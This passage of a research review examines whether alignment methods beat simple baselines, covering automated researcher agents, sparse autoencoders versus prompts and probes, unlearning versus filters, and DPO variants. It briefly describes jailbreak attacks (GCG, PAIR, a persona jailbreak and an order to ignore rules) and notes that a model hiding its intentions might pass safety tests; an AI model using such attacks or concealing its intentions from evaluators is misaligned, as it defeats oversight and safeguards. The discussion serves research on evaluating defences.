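Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the human baseline as a direct comparison, and that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of many noisy results. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" from the title and describes the human methods as "one-shot" in the abstract. This wording roughly matches what the result supports, which is that AI agents with many scored attempts found methods that did better on these benchmarks than experienced researchers' untested proposals. The result doesn't show that agents would beat researchers who could also run experiments. Anthropic's earlier study of weak-to-strong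 training came closer to testing that, since its two researchers had seven days to work on their methods.

A less prominent experiment in the same study has a fairer baseline. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had the same agents, tools and literature, and performed about equally well. This is reasonable evidence that current agents don't need a human's starting idea on problems like these, although the agents given one were free to abandon it if something else worked better.

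The best human and agent methods for deception were similar. Both trained Gemma 2 2B to keep its own honest answer under pressure, and both write-ups cited bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which did about as well as ACT in Irpan and colleagues' work. BCT with the same amount of tuning would therefore be a good baseline for both, because it would show how much each method added to published work.

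### Why fair comparisons are harder in alignment

Alignment researchers share fewer tests than researchers in fields such as image search, and even scores with the same name can measure different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, lists three different measures called a safety score or safe score. One requires that a model leak nothing, another averages safety for different kinds of users, and the third is a weighted score for medical safety. If a rival method's published score measures something else, a team has to rerun that method, which can take a lot of compute. With its default settings, GCG runs the model 256,000 times for each harmful prompt, or about 100 million times for a set of 400.

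Choosing a baseline is also hard because the right one depends on the threat model, which authors don't always state. Beyer and colleagues point out that some attacks test a single carefully prepared prompt, while others keep trying until something works. The second kind takes little compute per prompt, but a company could notice someone sending hundreds of similar requests. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on whether the company is assumed to be watching. Comparisons between defences also depend on the threat model. R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, also resists attacks that work in a similar way, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request. R2D2 could therefore look like the best defence or a mediocre one, depending on which attack is used in the comparison.

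The third difficulty is that much alignment research is meant for AI systems that don't exist yet. Navaie argues that alignment has to show that a harmful behaviour will not occur, whereas most machine learning shows that a system can do something. A benchmark average is weak evidence about rare failures, and a model that hides its intentions might pass the test. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Authors can then argue that prompts and filters work only on today's models and are not real alternatives to a new method. This is sometimes true, but it also gives authors an easy reason to leave out a baseline that would have beaten their method.

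## Do sparse autoencoders beat prompts and simple probes?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented case in alignment research of a popular method being tested against simple baselines. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, hoped SAEs would find the concepts a model uses and let people control and monitor the model using those concepts. In most published tests so far, prompts have steered models better than SAEs have, and simple probes have been better at detection. Some of these comparisons were uneven, though, and SAEs have been more useful for exploring data.

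### How an SAE feature steers and detects

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x*, a list of numbers from one layer of the model, into a much longer list of feature values *z*. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

*z* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction of the activation and the use of many features at once. A typical SAE for Gemma 2 9B turns about 3,500 numbers into 131,000 features. Only about ten or a hundred features, depending on the version, are active on any one token (a word or word fragment).

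Nobody decides in advance what the features should mean. After the autoencoder is trained, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms". The website Neuronpedia publishes many of these labels.

A researcher can detect a concept by checking whether the matching feature is active, or by training a small classifier on the values of several features. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's decoder column *d* to the activation *x*, giving *x* + α*d*. With a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, a large enough α should make the model bring up the bridge whatever the user asks. The researcher can also steer by fixing the feature at a chosen value before decoding.

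An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of each concept. An SAE is attractive because a lab can train it once, without labels, and get features for thousands of concepts.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of probe. They used two layers each from Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, so the SAE had a feature with the right label for every concept. For the methods that needed training, they provided 144 examples per concept. Half were answers into which GPT-4o-mini had worked the concept, and half were ordinary answers. The examples cost less than a cent per concept.

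In the steering test, each method had to make the model include the concept while it answered everyday instructions. A language model then gave each answer a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent English (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*), or 0 if any rating is 0

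In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the same scoring. In one example, they steered Gemma with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The answer was "Bonsoir" with a reminder to drink responsibly. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives a score of 1.5. In another example, they used a feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and the answer described Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0. An ordinary average would have given it 1.

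The score depends on the steering strength, α. If α is too small, the concept never appears, and if it is too large, the model's output stops making sense. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, chose the best one on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote one prompt per concept, and nobody tuned the prompts.

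The detection task was to tell whether a passage contained the concept. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the concept gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction, or rates the passage | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | – |
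| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE with examples | Uses the feature that best separates the 144 examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
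| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates the examples | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | Counts the words in the passage | – | 0.914 |

Prompting performed best on the steering test even though it got the least tuning. It outperformed even ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method.

Prompting's lead over LoReFT came from the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, both averaged about 0.71. On the 9B model, prompting rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77, while the SAE stayed at about 0.17. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but prompting may well improve with better models while steering vectors do not.

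Prompting did far better than the plain SAE at both tasks, and neither had any labelled examples. So the usual argument for SAEs, that they need no labels for a new concept, doesn't help them against prompts. Comparing the plain SAE with the difference in means would be unfair, because the difference in means had 144 labelled examples.

Using the examples to choose the SAE feature that best separated them raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. A feature that detects a concept well is evidently not always good for steering towards it. The improved detection score was also barely higher than the 0.914 from the bag-of-words baseline, which doesn't use the model's internals.

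SAEs did beat some supervised methods at steering, including the linear probe. Wu and colleagues also accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' weakness, because Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

### A reply with better labels

The AxBench paper's title ends "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded with a paper whose title ends "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines". They argue that AxBench had mostly tested bad labels.

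They replaced the labels using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that had little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best-matched pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each feature at 20 strengths and chose the best strength for each pair by cross-validation, which repeatedly picks a strength using some of the answers and scores it on the rest.

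On several forums, SAE steering now scored about the same as LoRA had in AxBench. This is a large improvement, because in AxBench LoRA averaged 0.59 on the 9B model and the SAE averaged 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept one of their two layers and four of the forums out of their tuning, which makes it less likely that they fitted the method to the test.

The title still overstates the paper's results. According to the list of contributions, SAE steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting on the AxBench benchmark", and prompting is the simplest baseline. SAE steering matches LoRA but doesn't outperform it. The title is true of weaker baselines such as the linear probe, but AxBench had already found that SAEs steered better than the probe.

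Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain, because the two methods were tested on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper, where LoRA learned each concept from 72 positive examples. They reran prompting on the new concepts, and its score also rose, possibly because those concepts were simpler. LoRA's score would probably have risen for the same reason.

The choice of concepts also favoured the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matched pairs, so they dropped every tag for which the SAE had no good feature. Their result therefore applies to concepts that an SAE represents well. A developer usually starts with a behaviour to change and can't swap it for an easier one. To match the SAE's supervision, someone would have to train LoRA on the same tags, choose its settings using as many graded answers, and pick the best of 20 prompts in the same way.

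It isn't clear that choosing a strength for each feature helped much. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the features' Neuronpedia labels, they got roughly the same result as AxBench. This suggests that most of the gain came from the choice of features and labels.

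One of their further checks supports this, because the features they had selected steered better than random ones even when both groups kept their old Neuronpedia labels. So some SAE features steer much better than you would expect from AxBench's average, and labelled data can help find them. This approach may not work for every SAE, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set.

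### Is prompting an unfair baseline?

Prompting is a fair baseline for someone who wants to control an instruction-trained model. The developer has already done the training, and anyone who can alter the model's activations can also type an instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the prompting baseline "can seem unfair", because developers trained the model precisely to follow instructions, but they also call the comparison important for most practical applications. They describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage to the model.

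The objection is stronger where prompting fails. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may ignore a prompt. A user or a malicious web page may also be able to override a prompt, but neither has access to the steering. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks as a weakness of prompting, but their scores come from ordinary instructions. To claim this advantage for steering, researchers would have to attack both methods and compare the results.

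Prompting is also an irrelevant baseline for testing whether a feature's label is accurate. The useful comparison is with other features, such as the randomly chosen ones Jørgensen and Hansen used.

### Other steering results from 2026

The best recent result for steering comes from a method that learns from prompts and uses no SAE. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same answers through a model with and without an instruction, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to find the change the prompt makes at each token. With an instruction to be sycophantic, the change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Most steering methods add the same vector at every token, so they don't act much like a prompt.

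Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the token:

*x* becomes *x* + α · max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*) · *d*

They trained *w*, *b* and *d* to reproduce either the changes a prompt makes or the answers it leads to. They report that the method outperforms earlier activation steering methods on three benchmarks, and that it "compare[s] favorably to prompting" on AxBench and on a test of adopting personas.

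The method needs a prompt that already works, so it can't replace prompting altogether. A judge can remove failed answers from the training data, and Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that this filtering might let steering outperform the prompt it imitates. A prompt tuned with the same judge, or a model fine-tuned on the filtered answers, would be a stronger baseline than an untuned prompt.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting worked better overall. Across three models, prompts scored about 3.0 on its combined measure, whether the target behaviour was broad or specific. The best activation method, a steering vector trained on data, averaged between 2.25 and 2.43 depending on the kind of behaviour. Adding a few examples to the prompt widened the gap, but activation methods could match or beat prompting when the target behaviour was broadest.

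That exception may help explain why the SAE method of Wedgwood and colleagues beat a prompt in five of the six comparisons given earlier. They wanted better answers in general, which is hard to specify in an instruction. In AxBench, the target is a named concept, so an instruction can state it completely. AxBench is therefore an easier test for prompting than many alignment problems would be.

### A hopeful post about probes

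SAEs seemed to have a better chance at detection. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels first studied this in a two-week research sprint and wrote it up in a post originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!"

They collected more than 60 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a message is spam or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. They expected an ordinary probe to win when there was plenty of clean data, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. With little data or many wrong labels, they thought SAEs could do better, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn the noise.

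In the first results, SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary methods 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. They beat logistic regression, the usual simple probe, on over 40% of the datasets when 30% of the training labels were wrong, and on over 60% when even more were wrong. The post concluded that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

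A method that wins 27% of the time is useful if people can tell beforehand which cases it will win, but the win rate doesn't measure whether they can. If they can't, they will sometimes choose the method when it is worse.

### The toolbox test

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this directly. They call their test the "quiver of arrows". It starts with a toolbox of existing methods. For each dataset, the researchers pick the method with the best validation score and record its score on the test set. They then add SAE probes to the toolbox, pick again and record the new test score:

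value added = test score of the pick with SAE probes − test score of the pick without them

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation set and 0.89 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone choosing between them by validation score would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test set. On another dataset, the SAE probe might add 0.02. If we counted only test-set wins, we would record the second case as a success and leave out the loss in the first.

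The toolbox had five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, with ten settings for each. The SAE probe ran logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. The study covered 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions that should have suited SAEs better. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. The procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average test score still didn't improve.

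Wrong labels also spoil the validation set, so for this test the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They again found no average advantage. In a later post, Subhash and Josh explained that some early wins on noisy data had come from picking the best test scores. When they chose using validation data instead, they could not reliably tell which method would do better, so those wins were probably luck.

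SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature was most active on the English phrase and didn't respond to the French one at all, so it had mostly learned the English wording rather than the concept its label suggested.

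The toolbox test measures what a method adds to the toolbox, so a new probe exactly as good as logistic regression would score zero. That makes it the right test for someone deciding whether to bother with SAEs, but a zero doesn't mean that SAE probes are bad. The result also depends on which methods are already in the toolbox.

### When the baseline could read the whole text

The probes so far had used only the last token's activations. An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used the whole text, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 of their datasets, taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text.

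| What the SAE probes could use | What the baselines could use | How often SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either | Either | 8.7% |

The SAE win rate jumped to 19.6% in a comparison where the SAE probes could use the whole text and the baselines could not. The team therefore built a baseline that could also use the whole text, an attention probe. It learns one vector that sets each token's weight and another that scores the token. Once this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell by more than half.

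The Anthropic study also gave its baseline the whole text, but it kept only the highest value that each number in the raw activations reached across the text, as it did for SAE features. One of those numbers rarely means anything by itself, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling works poorly. Treating both methods identically can therefore still produce a weak baseline.

Subhash and Josh describe a pattern in which SAEs would look promising, but the improvement would disappear once the two worked harder on a baseline. "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote. They added a note to the top of the first post saying their results were now "substantially more negative".

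Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that more work on SAE probes might have changed the result, but say that baselines should then get the same effort. They also tested eight SAE designs from the previous two years, and the improvement in newer designs was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to everyday AI safety. They trained probes to detect when a user is asking for help with something harmful, even if the request is disguised. They used about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B for training and tested the probes on 3,850 others from different sources, with kinds of disguise missing from the training data.

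A linear probe was almost perfect on the new requests, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature did not fit even the training data well. Probes that used about 20 features did, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. The team had predicted the opposite, because they expected a probe with only a few features to ignore accidental patterns and so cope better with unfamiliar data.

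The team checked whether their comparison had been unfair to SAEs. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's side of conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information.

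The baseline scored 0.999, so SAEs could hardly beat it, but they could have matched it and didn't. The team also had good reason to want a better result, since it had made Gemma Scope, the SAEs that AxBench and the other Gemma studies used. The study isn't fully independent of the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They based this decision on several negative results, including those from AxBench, and say that their own results alone would not have been enough. They expect SAEs to remain useful in some situations but doubt that SAEs will transform interpretability.

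### A more favourable result from OpenAI

Most of this evidence comes from one family of models and one collection of SAEs. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 features, trained at OpenAI. The four tasks were finding harassment, finding violence, spotting the model's own false answers to factual questions, and judging whether film reviews were positive.

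The simplest baseline was to ask the model a yes-or-no question about the text. This needs no training data and was often hard to beat with few training examples. With enough examples, every kind of probe could beat it, by an especially large margin for false answers. A model's activations can therefore contain information that the model doesn't give when asked directly.

The best method overall combined prompting and probing. Tillman and Mossing asked the model the question, then trained a probe on its activations from just before it answered. This probe needed fewer examples than the others and generally worked well on unfamiliar data. However, it requires running the model again on each text, while an ordinary probe can reuse activations the model has already produced.

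SAE probes that used the whole text generally beat an ordinary probe on the last token, so Tillman and Mossing recommend them when there isn't enough computing power to ask the model a question. But Kantamneni and colleagues also saw the SAE win rate rise, to 19.6%, when they made this comparison. Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention probe, which can also use the whole text, so the SAE probes' advantage may come from using more of the text. The SAE probes also generalised worse than the ordinary probe in two of four tests with a different language or format.

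The comparison with asking the model was uneven too. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the question and didn't let the model reason before answering, so they call their estimate of this baseline pessimistic. They also report that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on those tasks. Their results are stronger evidence for using probes than for the claim that those probes need an SAE.

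### SAEs with random parts

SAE developers often judge SAEs by other measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations and how easily a language model can describe their features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how an SAE that had learned very little would score on these measures.

They built three baselines by restricting parts of the SAE to random values and training the rest. One kept the decoder's directions exactly as they were at the random start. Another kept the encoder's directions fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. The third let the decoder's directions move, but only slightly, up to about 37 degrees from where they began. These are the headline results:

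| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a label predicts when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A partly random SAE can serve as a baseline, as a trivial rule does for other tests. An SAE has tens of thousands of features, so a few are likely to line up with almost any concept by chance. A score of 0.72 for detecting a concept with the best feature is weak evidence of learning when an SAE with random parts gets 0.69.

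The baseline whose directions could move somewhat during training generally came closest to matching the fully trained autoencoders. Turning a direction by 37 degrees can reflect a good deal of learning, so "random" is a loose description of this baseline. The stricter baselines, which kept either the encoder or the decoder completely fixed, did clearly worse on some measures. Their reconstruction accuracy fell to about 0.6, and their fact-changing scores were usually between 0.57 and 0.63. Full training therefore helps, but less than the usual scores suggest.

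Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth found 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

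### Exploring data

SAEs have been most useful for helping people notice things they weren't looking for. Before training their probes, Smith and colleagues checked which SAE features best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best was a feature for question marks. All the questions in the data were harmless, while the harmful requests were all commands, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and similar problems before comparing the methods. The linear probe benefited from these fixes too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs.

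Kantamneni and colleagues reported similar cases. In a dataset of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, a feature for full stops distinguished the two fairly well because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. In CoLA, a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar often conflicted with the official labels. One sentence labelled grammatical was "Our love their." When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the official label for about a quarter of them. On those disputed sentences, the single feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did.

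Here too, a simple baseline could find much of what the autoencoder found. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ordinary probe for ChatGPT's writing on a large collection of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the same flaw. The ordinary probe for grammar also picked out mislabelled sentences.

SAEs still had two practical advantages. The features already had labels on Neuronpedia, so finding the problem took much less work. An SAE also splits the evidence into many features, while an ordinary probe combines it into one score, which could hide a flaw that is only the second or third most important pattern. None of the accuracy scores in these studies measures that convenience. Subhash and Josh suggest measuring it with a benchmark in which people have to do a lot of interpretability work in a short time.

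## Do unlearning and preference-training methods beat simpler alternatives?

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model's weights. The simpler alternative is to leave the knowledge there and add an instruction or a filter that stops the model from using it. For a new preference-training method, the simpler alternative is usually an older method such as DPO, run with good settings on good data.

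### How unlearning works and how researchers score it

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model. The developer picks out a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and a retain set, which holds material to keep. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, give the general form of the loss that training tries to reduce:

total loss = λ₁ · forget + λ₂ · retain + λ₃ · custom

The forget term shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget set, while the retain term grows if the model gets worse at the retain set. The custom term is whatever a particular method adds. The λs set the balance between the terms, which is hard to get right. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model only to do badly on the forget set. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, it cut the model's recall to zero for both the unwanted articles and the ones it should have kept.

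Ideally, an unlearned model would match one that had never seen the forget set. TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, is small enough for researchers to train that second model. They then compare the two with a statistical test, whose *p*-value is called "forget quality". A high value means the test detected no significant difference between the models.

WMDP tests knowledge useful for weapons with multiple-choice questions, so successful unlearning should bring accuracy down to about 25%, the score for guessing. Researchers usually also run MMLU to check for damage to other knowledge.

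### Prompts and filters against fine-tuning

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested instructions and filters on three benchmarks previously used to test fine-tuning methods. For one of these, WMDP, their instruction was "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." For their filter, they used a small model, Llama 2 7B, to judge whether each question would suit a general college exam. If it would not, they instructed the main model to give a random wrong answer. They compared both approaches with published scores for RMU, a fine-tuning method from the WMDP paper.

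| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU virology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| Instruction | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 46.1% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 25.9% | 57.1% |

The filter lowered the biology score half as much as RMU did, and the cybersecurity score about two fifths as much. It did far less damage to harmless knowledge close to the target. RMU lowered the virology score to the level of guessing, while the filter lowered it by four points. The filter's lead on chemistry means little, because RMU's score there is identical to the untreated model's, which suggests that RMU's developers had not targeted chemistry.

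On TOFU, the instruction had no effect, but filters did very well. The simplest filter blocked anything that named a listed author. It stopped 92% to 100% of the answers about those authors, depending on how many were listed, and no other answers. It worked because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. It would give less protection to a real person who wanted their data removed, since people can ask about someone without naming them.

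The third benchmark has 300 questions about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 rates how familiar the model seems with the books. Instructing Llama 2 7B to forget the books halved its score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning did better. The instruction also lowered the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%. This is worse than guessing, so the instruction probably disrupted how the model handled the question format.

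Thaker and colleagues say that guardrails, their term for prompts and filters, can achieve results "comparable to finetuning". Their results support this claim better on TOFU than on WMDP biology or on Harry Potter with a small model. But they used short, generic instructions and a weak filter model, so their scores are closer to a lower bound on what guardrails can do.

### Which unlearning claims does a filter undercut?

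Suppose a lab reports that its new unlearning method cuts accuracy on dangerous biology questions from 64% to 31%. A filter is a fair baseline only if the lab keeps the model on its own servers. If it does, Thaker and colleagues' results apply, and the lab needs to show that its method stops more dangerous answers than a filter or does less damage.

If the lab plans to publish the weights, those results don't affect the claim. But the drop to 31% doesn't establish it either, because it measures only how the model answers as released, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, cite evidence that fine-tuning methods often suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge, and that more training can bring the knowledge back. The lab would have to measure how much training that takes, and compare its method with a simpler one that also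 changes the weights, such as fine-tuning the model to refuse.

Thaker and colleagues assumed "honest but curious" users who did not try jailbreaks. A lab that hosts its model and worries about jailbreaks would need to attack both the filter and the unlearned model. Pan and Wang tried two stock jailbreaks on their own filter, one that assigns the model an unrestricted persona and one that orders it to ignore its rules. Neither lowered the filter's refusal rate by more than a few points, but Pan and Wang had not designed either attack to beat this filter.

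### Do later papers include guardrails?

At least four papers from 2025 and 2026 compare their methods with filters. All four methods intervene while the model is running, so these are the papers most likely to include this comparison. They don't show whether papers on fine-tuning methods include it too.

Pan and Wang's method is itself a filter. It groups the forget set into clusters and uses a language model to write a refusal rule for each. The system checks whether each incoming question is close to any cluster, then uses a language model to decide whether the nearby rules apply. The table gives the share of questions refused with Llama 3 8B.

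| Filter | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based filter adapted from Thaker and colleagues | 39.5% | 63.7% | 32.8% | 14.5% |
| Pan and Wang, distance check only | 98.8% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 5.0% |
| Pan and Wang, full method | 96.8% | 97.1% | 93.4% | 3.1% |

The older filter did much worse than Pan and Wang's method, but it had only a description of the topic, while they appear to have built their clusters from the same WMDP questions they used for testing. The distance check alone, which they ran as an ablation, is a fairer baseline. It refused more of the dangerous questions than the full method and only two percentage points more of the harmless ones, and it took about a quarter of the time on dangerous questions. Most of the gain therefore came from measuring how close a question is to known examples, and the written rules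 added a little precision.

On TOFU, Pan and Wang also tested a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, another idea from Thaker and colleagues. In English, it did about as well as the new method. But with the largest forget set, it refused only 49% of French questions and 11% of Russian questions about the forgotten authors, while the new method refused 94% and 95%. This gap is better evidence for the new method than its lead over the instruction-based filter.

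Pan and Wang compared their filter with fine-tuning methods but left out the older guardrails. The filter reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on WMDP to roughly chance with no loss on MMLU, while RMU cut MMLU accuracy from 60.6% to 26.4%. In the WMDP paper, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point. Pan and Wang used a different model and applied RMU three times in a row, which may explain the larger drop, but poor settings could also have caused it.

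Deng and colleagues compared their method, GUARD, with an instruction and with an output filter. GUARD detects questions about material the model is meant to forget, looks up the original answer and stops the model from writing that answer's key phrases. It beats the plain filter on some measures but not on others.

| Measure | Untreated model | Model that never saw the data | Output filter | GUARD |
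|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality on TOFU (higher is better) | 0.000004 | 1.0 | 0.0002 | 0.165 |
| Exact recall of news articles (lower is better) | 58.4 | 20.8 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Recall of facts from those articles (lower is better) | 63.9 | 33.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

A model that had never read about an author would still guess at an answer. A filter that blocks the answer behaves nothing like that model, so its forget quality is low, but its recall scores are excellent because it reveals almost nothing. A newspaper that wants a chatbot to stop reproducing its articles would be satisfied with the filter. None of these scores reflect that GUARD has to keep the forgotten answers to look them up, which would be a problem for a company that had promised to delete them.

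Including a guardrail as a baseline doesn't help if the researchers run it badly. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study in which people carried out research ideas from humans and language models, includes a project on unlearning. The instruction and the filter scored about 1.9 there on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the new method scored 7.57. In Thaker and colleagues' experiments, their guardrails had scored 6.8 and 6.5. The re-run filter still got 56.0% on MMLU, so filtering itself seems unlikely to have ruined the model's conversation.

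Fine-tuning baselines can also get too little effort. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) includes guardrails but runs the competing fine-tuning methods with default settings. RMU's original training texts for WMDP were not public, so the researchers trained on question-and-answer pairs instead.

### How PPO and DPO work

PPO trains the language model to maximise the average reward its answers get from a reward model, minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. PPO takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate new answers throughout training.

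DPO usually trains on judged pairs that developers collected in advance. For a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, its loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊) ) − log( π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the preferred answer rises relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer. β controls how strongly the model responds to the preferences.

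Researchers have proposed dozens of variations on this formula. One of the best known, SimPO, drops the starting model, divides each answer's log probability by its length, and requires the preferred answer to win by a margin γ. Length-normalised DPO also divides by length but keeps the starting model.

### Do the newer variants beat DPO?

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models with eight of these methods using the same pipeline, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On a summarising task, seven of the eight beat the reference summaries 90% to 93% of the time. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, SimPO scored highest with Llama 3.1 8B at 21.5%, compared with 19.0% for DPO, but the error margins overlapped. SimPO also scored highest with Mistral 7B, so it may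 have a small advantage on ArenaHard.

Equal treatment greatly helped some of the weaker methods. ORPO normally combines ordinary fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, and in that form it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, another test of instruction following. When Gorbatovski and colleagues split them into two stages, ORPO scored 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. A paper that used the published form of ORPO as its baseline could have reported a gain of 8.6 points for plain DPO.

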